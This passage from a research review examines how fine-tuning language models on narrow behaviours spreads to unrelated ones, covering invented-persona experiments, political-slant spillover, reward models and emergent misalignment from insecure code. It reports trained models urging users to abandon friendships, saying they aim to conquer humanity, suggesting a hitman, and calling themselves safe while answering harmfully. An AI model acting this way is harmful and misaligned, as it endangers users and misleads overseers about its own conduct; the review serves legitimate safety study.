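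Across the three characters and two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers after both stages of training, and in none after either stage alone. For example, a model that had trained on the Ducky documents and then learned to explain science like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships drift away. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 judged the same answers, both put the range at 25% to 93%.

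The persona account fits this pattern. The documents teach the model about a new character, Ducky, but give little evidence that Ducky would appear in an ordinary chat, so the model assigns Ducky a probability near zero there. Explanations in the voice of a rubber duck are much more likely to come from Ducky than from an ordinary assistant. Training on them raises Ducky's probability, which also makes the model more likely to give Ducky's advice about friendship.

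Hahm and colleagues tested whether any further fine-tuning would produce the second behaviour by training Qwen3.5-9B on similar behaviours that the documents did not describe, such as a preference for cats. The model learned these completely, but the second behaviour appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the first behaviour. In a separate test, they skipped the second stage of training and asked for the first behaviour in a system prompt. The second behaviour then appeared in about half of the answers. With the same prompts, it never appeared in a model without the document training.

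| Character | Trained behaviour | Untrained behaviour | Untrained behaviour after similar training | Untrained behaviour from a prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacias | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) | 56% |
| Quanquer | Is interested in quantum mechanics | Aims to conquer humanity | 0% (AI), 10% (chemistry) | 47% |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages human friendships | 4% (Mickey Mouse), 0% (a teacher) | 45% |

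The figures in the last column are averages over three wordings of the prompt, and individual wordings ranged from 21% to 73%.

The model may have learned some of this selectivity directly from the documents. The instructions for writing about Acaciawl stated that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. A model that had learned this rule would avoid acacias after training on cats or eagles. But Ducky's instructions contained no such rule, and the results for Ducky were just as selective.

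The couplings did not always work in both directions. Training on the second behaviour brought out the first in 100% of answers for Acaciawl and 97% for Quanquer, but in none for Ducky. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the plain style of the training answers against friendship worked against the duck's voice. In Bayesian terms, if Ducky is 1.2 times as likely as another speaker to give the advice but only half as likely to use the plain style, the whole answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.6, which is evidence against Ducky. This explanation would reconcile the result with the persona account, but the experiment didn't test it.

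The study covers only three invented characters and two fairly small models. About half of the text in the first stage came from synthetic documents that presented the link between behaviours as an established fact. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether models also learn such links from ordinary pretraining text, where a link would usually have exceptions and take up a much smaller share of the data. Their error bars cover repeated sampling from the trained models but not repeated training runs.

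### Behaviours that no document describes together

Hahm and colleagues also tested whether couplings can form a chain. For each character, they added 1,000 documents that linked the second behaviour to a third. For Ducky, the documents described an AI that wants an exclusive relationship with its user and recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates, hoping to cause trouble between friends. The new documents did not name Ducky. A language model checked all 8,098 documents in the three datasets and found none that attributed the first and third behaviours to the same character.

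After training only on the duck's style of explanation, Qwen3.5-9B recommended whisky in 64% of answers. Quanquer's third behaviour, saying it wanted a vast energy-collecting structure around the star Polaris, appeared in 71%. Acaciawl's third behaviour, naming the South Korean city of Gumi as its favourite, appeared in 100%. All three behaviours stayed at 0% when the model went through only one of the two training stages.

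Some documents might link a cheerful tone to flattery, and others might link flattery to reckless financial advice. Training a model to be cheerful could then make its financial advice reckless, even though no document mentioned both a cheerful tone and reckless financial advice. Checking documents one at a time would not reveal this kind of correlation.

A sum over fixed personas does not explain the result. If the model stored Ducky and the unnamed whisky recommender as separate characters, training on the duck's style would raise only Ducky's weight, and the model would not recommend the whisky. The model must have connected the two sets of documents somehow. It may have inferred that Ducky, who also wants to keep users away from their friends, would recommend whisky too. Acaciawl's documents make this kind of inference especially easy, because they state that anyone who prefers acacias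 has Gumi as their favourite city. Alternatively, the model may have linked the first behaviour to the second and the second to the third without representing a character.

### Characters or associated features

A simpler account of spillover doesn't involve characters. Pretraining might give a model separate features for conservative views on tax, conservative views on crime and a formal tone, with links of varying strength between them. Training that strengthens one feature would then strengthen the features linked to it. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines a "persona" as any consistent pattern of behaviour that one can describe briefly, which fits this account equally well.

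Hahm and colleagues ruled out one very simple version, in which the two behaviours are coupled because their internal directions overlap. They added the first behaviour's direction to the model's internal activity while it answered. The second behaviour then appeared in at most 60% to 90% of answers, depending on the character. When they first removed any overlap with the second behaviour's direction, the highest rates were still 60% to 80%. These rates come from the best of many combinations of layer and steering strength, with ten answers for each, so they don't show how large the effect usually is. The model may still have learned a link between the two features.

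*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives stronger evidence that a character's other traits affect whether a model adopts its habits. It fine-tuned models on short stories in which helpful characters began talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. In ordinary chats afterwards, the Assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit more often. A simple learned link between being told not to do something and talking about bees or crows would not explain this difference. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, it adopted more of the dismissive characters' habit instead.

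In another experiment, characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while the narration described body language that suggested they disliked the work. The fine-tuned Assistant became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. The stories never stated this preference, so the model apparently inferred a trait from the narration and applied it in a new setting. *Story Imprinting* also notes a possible conflict with the persona selection model, because the stories contained only humans. On a strict reading, a story about a person is evidence only about that person, not about the Assistant.

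If the persona account is right, traits that go together in people should tend to change together in models. The forecasts Hunter and colleagues compared give this limited support, because correlations between traits in people predicted the spillover much less well than a system prompt asking for the trait did. The associations a model learns between traits may, however, come from novels and online arguments and differ from the correlations psychologists measure.

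Further evidence comes from models that misbehaved on other subjects after researchers fine-tuned them on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined the written reasoning of o3-mini, an OpenAI model, after reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect advice. The model named another character, such as "AntiGPT", in its reasoning on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice did. This suggests that the model associates the behaviour with a character, although naming the character could be another effect of the training rather than the cause of the bad answers.

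If fine-tuning on harmful data selected one malicious character, the model's description of itself should match its behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six harmful datasets. They asked each resulting model which of two AI systems it resembled, one clearly safe and well-intentioned and the other clearly not. Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice chose the harmful system in at least 96% of trials. Models trained on insecure code or bad legal or security advice always chose the safe one. Yet these models gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of questions when asked each one ten times.

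A preliminary analysis by Weckauff and colleagues found that the models' internal directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles. This is easy to explain if the models represent the two as separate features. The persona account can also explain it, since some characters do harm while claiming to be good, but it did not predict which datasets would produce a model that behaves this way.

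In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a shared structure in the model before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in the model's activity gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and these sets overlapped far more than random ones would. Removing the shared directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced broadly harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced harmful answers up to 45.4% of the time.

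These results suggest that fine-tuning used something already in the model. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it doesn't isolate what made the behaviour spread. A general feature for recklessness, with no character behind it, would also produce the same results in both tests. Because the model had already been through instruction training, Nadaf could not tell whether the structure came from pretraining.

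Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed amount of harmful data over four subjects produced more misbehaviour elsewhere, and treats this as a test of whether the model is inferring something about an author or the misbehaviour is just a by-product of optimisation. But the small model in the previous section can behave the same way even though it contains no author. If training continues until the answers fit, training on one topic raises right-leaning answers on an untrained topic to 50%, and training on four topics raises them to 77%.

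In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) could induce or reverse misbehaviour by changing the strength of single features. Fine-tuning on human-written documents relevant to those features did not reliably cause misbehaviour, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. One explanation, consistent with the persona account, is that an answer, unlike a web document, is evidence about whoever is answering. Vetter and colleagues raise another possibility, that the phrasing of model-written text may have made the difference.

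### Predictions that could separate the two accounts

The sum over personas leads to a testable numerical prediction. If a model mixes two fixed personas, one safe and one unsafe, and training changes only their weights, then the rates of unsafe advice on two subjects both rise in proportion to the unsafe persona's weight. Plotting one rate against the other in ordinary percentages therefore gives a straight line, however training changed the weight.

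Mukherjee and colleagues measured such pairs of rates in five models under many training settings. They used a probit scale, which spreads out percentages close to 0 and 100. When training updated every layer, the results from all five models lay close to a single straight line for each pair of subjects. This pattern is consistent with a shared cause. Over a limited range, a straight line on the probit scale can be hard to distinguish from one in ordinary percentages.

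But the line changed when they trained only a few layers. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. So once a model had learned the unsafe medical advice well, training only the last layers led to less unsafe advice about repairs at the same rate of unsafe medical advice. A single weight on a fixed persona can't produce that difference. Weights that vary with the prompt could, but then a shift on one topic wouldn't have to reach every other topic. Sycophancy, however, spread almost fully whichever layers they trained, as one would expect of a single trait that the model uses on all subjects.

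A variation on the coupling experiment would test the role of characters more directly. The documents could describe two friends, one who loves owls and one who loves acacias, so that the two preferences appear together as often as before but never in the same person. Training on the owl preference should still bring out the acacia preference if links come from co-occurrence in the text, but not if they come from characters.

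A second variation would use two characters who both love owls. The first speaks in verse and prefers acacias, and the second speaks in prose and prefers oaks. The developers then train the model on answers in verse that name the owl. Suppose each character starts with a weight of 5%, and each training answer is 1.1 times as likely to come from the first character as from the ordinary assistant, but only 0.9 times as likely to come from the second. After 50 answers, Bayes' rule gives the first character 87% and the second almost nothing, so oaks should become less common. If the model had learned only pairwise links, oaks should become more common, because owls go with both trees.

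The second test works only if the links between features are simple, with one feature predicting another. A network could also learn that owls and verse together predict acacias, much as helpfulness and a certain trigger together led to bees in the story experiment. With enough such links, the features would behave as a group, and "persona" would be a convenient name for that group.

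## Evidence on political and cultural topics

The accounts based on characters and on linked features both predict that a slant learned on one political subject will appear on others. Researchers have tested this by training models on one subject and measuring the opinions they express on others. But fine-tuning of any kind can change those opinions, so a rightward shift after training on right-leaning data may have little to do with the data's slant.

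### Common and specific shifts

To isolate the effect of the slant, researchers can compare models trained on right-leaning and left-leaning versions of the same data, as in the economics experiment. Suppose opinions have a score from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and right-leaning training changes the score by R and left-leaning training by L. The average change, (R + L)/2, is the common part of the shift, which occurs whatever the slant. Half the difference, (L − R)/2, is the specific part, which depends on the slant. If R is −0.10 and L is +0.30, the common part is +0.10 and the specific part is 0.20. Both models therefore share a leftward shift of 0.10, and the slant moved each a further 0.20 in its own direction. Only the specific part counts as spurious under the earlier definition.

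The split is less reliable near the ends of the scale. A model that starts at 0.9 can move at most 0.1 to the left but up to 0.9 to the right, so the slant alone can produce an apparent common drift to the right.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, fine-tuned separate versions of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on left-leaning and right-leaning answers to 1,000 questions about one of six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race or science. GPT-4 wrote both answers to each question. The researchers removed training questions that touched on any of the other five topics. GPT-4 then labelled the trained models' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1).

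Training the models on left- or right-leaning answers shifted them in the direction of the slant on most topics, including ones they weren't trained on. For example, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. Some rightward shifts were close to 2, the largest possible, partly because the models started out leaning left and had more room to move in that direction. Training on 100 examples was enough to shift a model across topics, and the effect remained when only 2% of the training data was slanted.

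GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the results, so the models might only have learned phrases that GPT-4 associates with each side. Chen and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels against those of three human annotators and two other models, and found high agreement. They also gave the trained models the Political Compass, a questionnaire that doesn't rely on GPT-4's judgement.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, used the same data to look for the cause inside four open models. For each topic, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the model, then found the neurons (single internal units) whose activity differed most between the two. About 4% of neurons differed on all six topics, and under 1% differed only on particular topics. When they copied the activity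 of the neurons that differed on all six topics from a right-leaning version into the original model, its answers moved right on every topic. Copying the activity of topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on that topic.

This resembles the small model with one shared weight and one weight per topic. If the resemblance is real, freezing the general neurons during training should reduce spillover, and it did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the typical shift on untrained topics fell from 0.63 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, while freezing randomly chosen neurons did not reduce it. Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of about 20%, which matches the absolute fall of 0.21. The relative reduction is about a third, so most of the spillover must have come from changes outside the general neurons.

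### Economics answers and the breadth of the shift

The data in these two studies are openly political. Graham and colleagues used material that a company might plausibly train on, and their study is the most detailed so far. Their right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the 200 economics questions were in academic prose, and they made a second version of each set with the same content in ChatGPT's usual conversational tone. Another pair of datasets contained answers to 62 practical questions about business and finance.

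They also made two pairs of datasets about music. In the first pair, either a country music fan or a fan of pop, indie and hip-hop answered 100 questions. In the second, either a classical-music snob or an open-minded listener answered 150 questions about taste.

To test the trained models, the researchers wrote about 500 prompts on other subjects and had GPT-4.1 score the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Ten categories of prompts covered subjects such as criminal justice, medicine and cultural taste, and eight covered everyday matters such as holidays and food. The researchers defined breadth as the range of categories in which the average score differed significantly from the original model's.

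By this measure, training on right-leaning and left-leaning economics had equally broad effects. The right-leaning model moved significantly right in all ten main categories, from −0.13 on cultural taste to −0.32 on criminal justice, and the left-leaning model moved left in all ten, by 0.15 to 0.23. But the balanced model also moved significantly right in all ten, by an average of 0.05. Breadth counts small and large shifts equally, so it can't distinguish the effect of a slant from a slight general drift.

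The balanced model's drift seems to depend on tone. The conversational version moved by only about 0.015 on average and the business version by less than 0.01. If economics itself had right-leaning implications, the conversational version should have moved about as far as the academic one, since both had the same content. The conversational tone also weakened the effect of the slanted data, but by a smaller proportion.

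The table shows the average shift over the ten main categories for each pair of opposite versions. The results come from a rerun with five answers per prompt, so the economics figures differ slightly from the −0.19 and +0.17 quoted earlier. The model is GPT-4.1 except in the last row.

| Training data | Right-leaning version | Left-leaning version | Common part | Specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
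| Economics, academic tone | −0.20 | +0.19 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Economics, conversational tone | −0.13 | +0.16 | +0.02 | 0.14 |
| Business and finance | −0.13 | +0.15 | +0.01 | 0.14 |
| Country music or pop and hip-hop | −0.22 | +0.15 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| Classical snob or open-minded listener | −0.03 | +0.16 | +0.06 | 0.09 |
| Academic economics, half the data generic | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.04 | 0.06 |
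| Academic economics, Gemma-3 12B | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.02 | 0.06 |

In the first four rows, the specific part is several times as large as the common part, which is good evidence that the slant in the answers caused most of the shift. The result for the business questions is perhaps the most worrying for developers, because these questions are about things like revenue forecasts and pricing, and the slant in the answers is incidental to the advice.

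Training on another dataset of 50 answers about workplace policy moved the model left by 0.15, but this dataset had no right-leaning counterpart. Its answers also dealt with pronouns and unequal promotion, which are close to political topics, so part of the shift may not show an effect on unrelated topics.

### Generic data and a second model

For the sixth row, Graham and colleagues added 200 generic examples about programming, productivity and how-to questions to the 200 economics ones. The right-leaning shift almost disappeared and the left-leaning one fell by about half. They suggest that dilution weakens right-leaning training more because that training works against GPT-4.1's original leftward lean. The specific part fell from 0.20 to 0.06, so the generic data removed about 70% of the slant's effect.

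In Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, the slanted versions again moved in opposite directions. But the balanced version moved 0.06 to the right of the original model, further than the right-leaning version, which moved 0.04. The difference between the left- and right-leaning versions still shows an effect of slant, though the result doesn't show that right-leaning economics answers move the model further right than balanced ones do.

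A different test of the same Gemma models, in which they chose between a right-leaning and a left-leaning option, gave a clearer result. The original model picked the left-leaning option 39% of the time, the balanced model 32% and the right-leaning model 21%.

### Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

Graham and colleagues' second measure, amplification, is the shift after fine-tuning minus the shift in the original model when its prompt contains five of the training examples. The prompt also includes an instruction to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, which makes it harder for fine-tuning to produce the larger shift.

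On new economics questions, prompting shifted the answers nearly as much as fine-tuning did. Right-leaning examples in the prompt moved them by −0.21, compared with −0.26 for fine-tuning, and left-leaning examples moved them by +0.17, compared with +0.24. On other subjects, left-leaning examples in the prompt produced about three-quarters of the shift that fine-tuning did, but right-leaning examples produced almost none. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved the answers left by 0.07, while fine-tuning moved them right by 0.28.

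A few examples in a prompt are therefore a less dependable preview of fine-tuning than the researchers suggest. Separating the common and specific parts explains some of the lopsidedness. Averaged over the ten categories, prompting shifted answers by about −0.01 with right-leaning examples and +0.15 with left-leaning ones, which is a common shift of 0.07 to the left plus a specific shift of 0.08 in the direction of the examples. Any set of examples seems to have drawn out the model's existing leftward lean, hiding the effect of the right-leaning ones. On the specific part alone, fine-tuning had about 1.3 times the effect of prompting on economics and about 2.5 times on other subjects.

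Some of this difference may come from the amount of data. Fine-tuning used 200 examples four times each, while the prompt contained five. As in the earlier calculation with the conservative commentator, 200 answers are much stronger evidence of a slant than five. A prompt with all 200 examples would test whether changing the weights has an effect beyond that of the extra evidence.

Amplification can also be small. Graham and colleagues applied their method to another group's model, which had learned to claim that it was conscious. That model expressed 20 related attitudes in 31.5% of answers on average, compared with 27.4% for the original model with ten examples in its prompt.

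### Extreme answers to open questions

Averages can hide rare but serious changes. Graham and colleagues asked each model eight questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?" and collected 20 answers to each. These questions don't invite an extreme reply, and GPT-4.1 gave none before fine-tuning. After it was trained on right-leaning economics in academic prose, the judge labelled 28% of its answers extreme. In one, the model attributed differences between racial groups to skills and preferences more than to discrimination.

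| Training data | Extreme answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics, academic tone | 28% |
| Right-leaning economics, conversational tone | 2% |
| Right-leaning business and finance | 8% |
| Balanced economics, academic tone | 0% |
| Left-leaning economics, academic tone | 1% |
| Country music | 51% |

The 28% is an average of very different rates, including 70% for the question about Jewish people and 0% for the questions about gay marriage and women in leadership. With only eight questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 48%. The contrast with the balanced and left-leaning models is still strong evidence that the slant mattered, and the 2% rate in the conversational tone suggests that the academic voice mattered too. Six of the eight questions concern groups that the far right frequently targets, so the set is poorly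 suited to finding left-wing extremism.

The researchers also wrote 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, many of which already stated such a view. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.09 for extremity, and the right-leaning and balanced economics models both scored 0.28. On a similar set for left-wing views, the right-leaning model rose from 0.11 to 0.31, not far below the left-leaning model's 0.37. Much of the change on these prompts therefore occurred regardless of the political slant of the economics data. Fine-tuning may have made the model more willing to go along with leading questions, whatever their politics.

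In a rerun of the right-wing set, the right-leaning model did score higher than the balanced one (0.40 versus 0.29). Small gaps on these prompts may therefore mean little.

### Sports teams and the role of real-world correlations

The music results suggest that the correlation in society between country music and conservative politics can predict spillover. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* tested a similar prediction and got a different result. Terry made both the coastal and the southern version by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 100 repetitions of the question "What's your favorite sports team?", each answered with a different team.

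Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern model more conservative. He asked both to rate nine items from 0 to 9, including gay marriage, abortion, immigration and the two main parties. For eight of the nine items, the original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number. Both trained models spread their answers more widely, and on some questions the centre moved by several points. They sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, while the original almost always gave 9.

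But both models became more supportive of the right to bear arms, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. The common part of the change was large and the specific part was close to zero, so the teams' region can't explain most of the change.

Terry suggests two other causes. The original model usually says it has no personal opinions, and training on a hundred confident preferences may have taught it to express some. The trained models had also become less coherent, so their answers on wider topics may be mostly noise. When he asked the southern model to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, one answer defended the rating, another said it should have been 9, and a third called marriage equality a basic human right.

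The result is evidence against the simple claim that correlations between people's views predict which other topics fine-tuning will affect. A weaker version could still be true, because the training examples may not have suggested a Southern fan at all. A list of team names reveals little about the person who likes them, and few real fans have a hundred favourite teams. The country-music answers expressed values as well as tastes. One recommended songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy". Training a model only on the names of country singers would show whether the political shift comes from the musical preference or from remarks like this one.

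The classical-music snob is another difficult case. After that training, GPT-4.1 moved right on personal relationships by 0.19 but left on the environment by 0.08. Graham and colleagues point out that a snobbish music professor doesn't fit neatly on the political right. In Hunter and colleagues' comparison of forecasts, correlations between people's traits also predicted spillover only weakly. Such correlations can suggest the direction of a shift when the training answers express a recognisable outlook, but they predict the details poorly.

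### Reward models trained on facts

The experiments described so far used training data that expressed an opinion or at least a preference. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on plain facts could also change a model's political lean. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open family of base models, as reward models that score true statements above false ones. The statements came from four datasets covering science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and obvious everyday facts.

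The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic. The left-leaning statements got the higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap usually grew with model size. If the 12 results were independent coin tosses, at least 11 would favour the left about 0.3% of the time, but they aren't independent, because the models come from one family and scored the same statements.

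Fulay and colleagues tried to rule out two explanations for the reward models' political lean. The first was political content in the factual data. Keyword searches and manual checks found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers removed it before training. The second was style. For example, words such as "not" might be more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones. To test this, they trained a simple classifier that used only sequences of up to three words. On the everyday facts, which language models had written, the classifier showed a lean similar to the reward models'. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relation to theirs. Style may therefore explain one of the four results, though such a simple classifier would miss subtler features of style.

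The lean also varied by topic. The researchers fitted a regression with an overall effect of political side and an adjustment for each topic. For each topic, the sum of the two is the reward for right-leaning statements minus the reward for left-leaning ones.

| Topic | Overall effect | Topic adjustment | Advantage of right-leaning statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.050 | −0.182 | −0.232 |
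| Climate change | −0.050 | −0.016 | −0.066 |
| Taxation | −0.050 | +0.081 | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | −0.050 | +0.201 | +0.151 |

A single link between truth and the left would not produce these opposite signs. Facts about climate do not explain the pattern either, because the lean was much stronger on labour unions, a subject that has little to do with basic science.

The experiment had no baseline to show how much of the left lean came from training on truth. Base models don't give reward scores, so there was no lean in the scores to measure before training. A baseline could have come from training the same models on the same statements with the labels "true" and "false" assigned at random. If left-leaning statements still scored higher, the lean would have come from the base model or the statements.

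Later work makes it more plausible that the political lean came from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma, and traced differences in their values to the probabilities that the pretrained models assigned to words. The differences also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. This shows that a reward model can inherit values that it didn't learn from its own training data, though it doesn't show that Pythia leaned left before it was trained to score facts.

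Others have found the same trend with size in ordinary chat models. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave popular models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares a voter's views with those of the parties. The models agreed more with left-leaning parties, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. The language of the questions also affected the results. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews the literature and describes a mild to strong leftward lean in most leading models, but it also cites work in which the same models lean left on some topics and right on others. The cause of the lean in models trained on facts remains unexplained.

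### Survey answers that moved closer to the public's

Training on one subject can also improve answers on others, as in the survey experiment described earlier. For that experiment, *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* used the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and questions on eight topics, including religion, gender and technology, from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

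The Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's fell for nearly every pair of topics. This distance depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to make the two sets of answers match. Training on politics and training on COVID brought some of the largest improvements on questions about trust. A natural reading is that the model learned how opinions on these subjects are correlated.

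A much simpler change, a drop in the model's certainty, could have caused part of the gain. When asked how high a priority the government should give to education spending, about 54% of Americans chose "top priority", 34% the next option, 8% the third and 4% the last. Suppose an untrained model assigns 97% probability to the first option and 1% to each of the others. Its distance from the public, scaled so that the maximum is 1, is 0.19. If training on an unrelated topic only makes the model less certain, so that it assigns 70% to the first option and 10% to each of the others, the distance falls to 0.10 even though the model has learned nothing about education.

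Making the original model less certain by one fixed amount, without any fine-tuning, reduced the average distance across all the questions from 0.22 to 0.17. Full fine-tuning on a mixture of topics reduced it to 0.13 on new questions. The cross-topic test compared each trained model with the original at its usual level of certainty, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain if the original were also made less certain. The gains were largest on questions about trust, which suggests that some would remain, since a general loss of certainty has no obvious reason to help most on that topic.

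Either kind of gain is useful if the aim is to represent public opinion. But fine-tuning also made the model less certain and less accurate on most of a sample of subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each MMLU question has one right answer, so reflecting a spread of opinion doesn't help.

### How the tests can mislead

Most of the political results depend on scores from another language model. If this judge scores every answer 0.1 too far left, the error cancels when researchers subtract the original model's score from the trained model's. An error that varies with something training changed, such as tone, doesn't cancel. For example, if the judge scored academic prose as more conservative than it is, every model trained on academic answers would appear to shift right, including the balanced one.

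Graham and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating the measurement without a judge. They gave the models 1,506 questions from Pew surveys and compared the answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. The original model was closer to Democrats by 0.047. Training on right-leaning economics reduced this gap to 0.008, and training on left-leaning economics raised it to 0.072. Balanced economics reduced it to 0.034, but balanced economics in a conversational tone left it almost unchanged at 0.046. The balanced model's drift was therefore probably real, though small.

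The survey also showed narrower spillover. The two slanted models differed widely on gun policy but hardly at all on race, automation or trust in science, even though the right-leaning model had given extreme answers to open questions about race. In a third test, the models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. The left-leaning model chose the left-leaning option 84% of the time, and the right-leaning model chose it 23% of the time. How much the models appear to have changed can therefore depend on the test format.

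Tone was a bigger problem in the food-safety experiments, where the judge scored answers on a scale from scientific to credulous. The control was 46 prompts about hobbies, games and practical skills, which had shown almost no political shift after training on economics. After training on food safety, the score on these prompts fell by 0.27 with the plain scientific style and rose by 0.27 with the style of a wellness magazine. Questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing leave little room for credulity, so the judge was probably scoring tone as well as belief. The increase of 0.55 on architecture may also partly reflect tone.

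Unchanged answers to control questions also don't prove much. Questions about jigsaw puzzles have no left-wing or right-wing answer, so they can't reveal a political drift that the slant in the training data didn't cause. A better control is to ask the same political questions of models trained on different data, such as the balanced and opposite versions.

The wording of a question is another source of error. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that politically loaded terms and built-in assumptions shift the positions that models express, and sometimes reverse them. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), changes to the prompt altered a Mistral model's stance on 19 of 24 issues. Using identical questions before and after fine-tuning removes part of the problem, but if fine-tuning makes a model more suggestible, a loaded question will produce a shift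 that a neutral one would not. Zhang and colleagues ran this risk by instructing their models to convey a political leaning and giving the judge only two labels, left and right, so that even an answer with no clear position had to count as one or the other.

Researchers also choose which topics to test, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge that they could detect only the shifts they thought to look for. But testing more topics makes false positives more likely. After Graham and colleagues added generic data, the right-leaning model still shifted significantly in two of ten categories. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, at least two would appear significant about 9% of the time even if nothing had changed. The shift of −0.10 on the environment is large enough to survive a correction for ten tests, but the shift of −0.04 on science and technology is not. Terry fixed his nine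 questions in advance, so he couldn't pick the most striking ones afterwards.

Graham and colleagues trained one GPT-4.1 model on each dataset, so their confidence intervals reflect variation between prompts but not between training runs. A second run on the same data, with the examples in a different order, might produce a model with different opinions. Repeating the training several times on each dataset would show how much models differ when their training data are the same. A specific part no larger than that difference would not be evidence of spillover from the slant.

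## Whether misalignment after narrow training is a spurious correlation

The economics and music answers in the political experiments expressed a point of view, but spillover can also start from training data that contains only computer code. After training on code with hidden security flaws, some models recommend violence or praise Nazi ideology in reply to harmless questions. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model harmful or deceptive on unrelated subjects. This is clearly a form of spillover, but it is less clear that a spurious correlation causes it.

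### Insecure code and eight questions

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw, so the user got no warning. On new coding requests, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers also asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For example, it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband.

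GPT-4o also scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. The researchers excluded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the remaining answers as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment, according to the supplement to their article.

The effect was stronger in OpenAI's more capable models. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. The eight questions make the effect look more common than it is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers chose them afterwards because those questions had produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 6% of the time.

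### Replications in other models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. In separate runs, they trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Another model then scored completions of 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Like the comparison of right-leaning and left-leaning models, this excludes changes that any similar fine-tuning would cause.

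GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both runs. Three others did so in one run, and the remaining seven in neither. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B each have more than 200 billion weights, but this threshold seems specific to insecure code. Betley and colleagues cite later work in which bad medical, financial and sports advice produced misalignment in models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights.

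The table shows misalignment rates that Chua and others measured after training on different kinds of data. The zero comes from Schreiber and Goldstein's summary of the same research, and the other figures come from the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the article.

| Training data | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad security advice | 51% | 14% |
| Bad medical advice | 48% | 18% |
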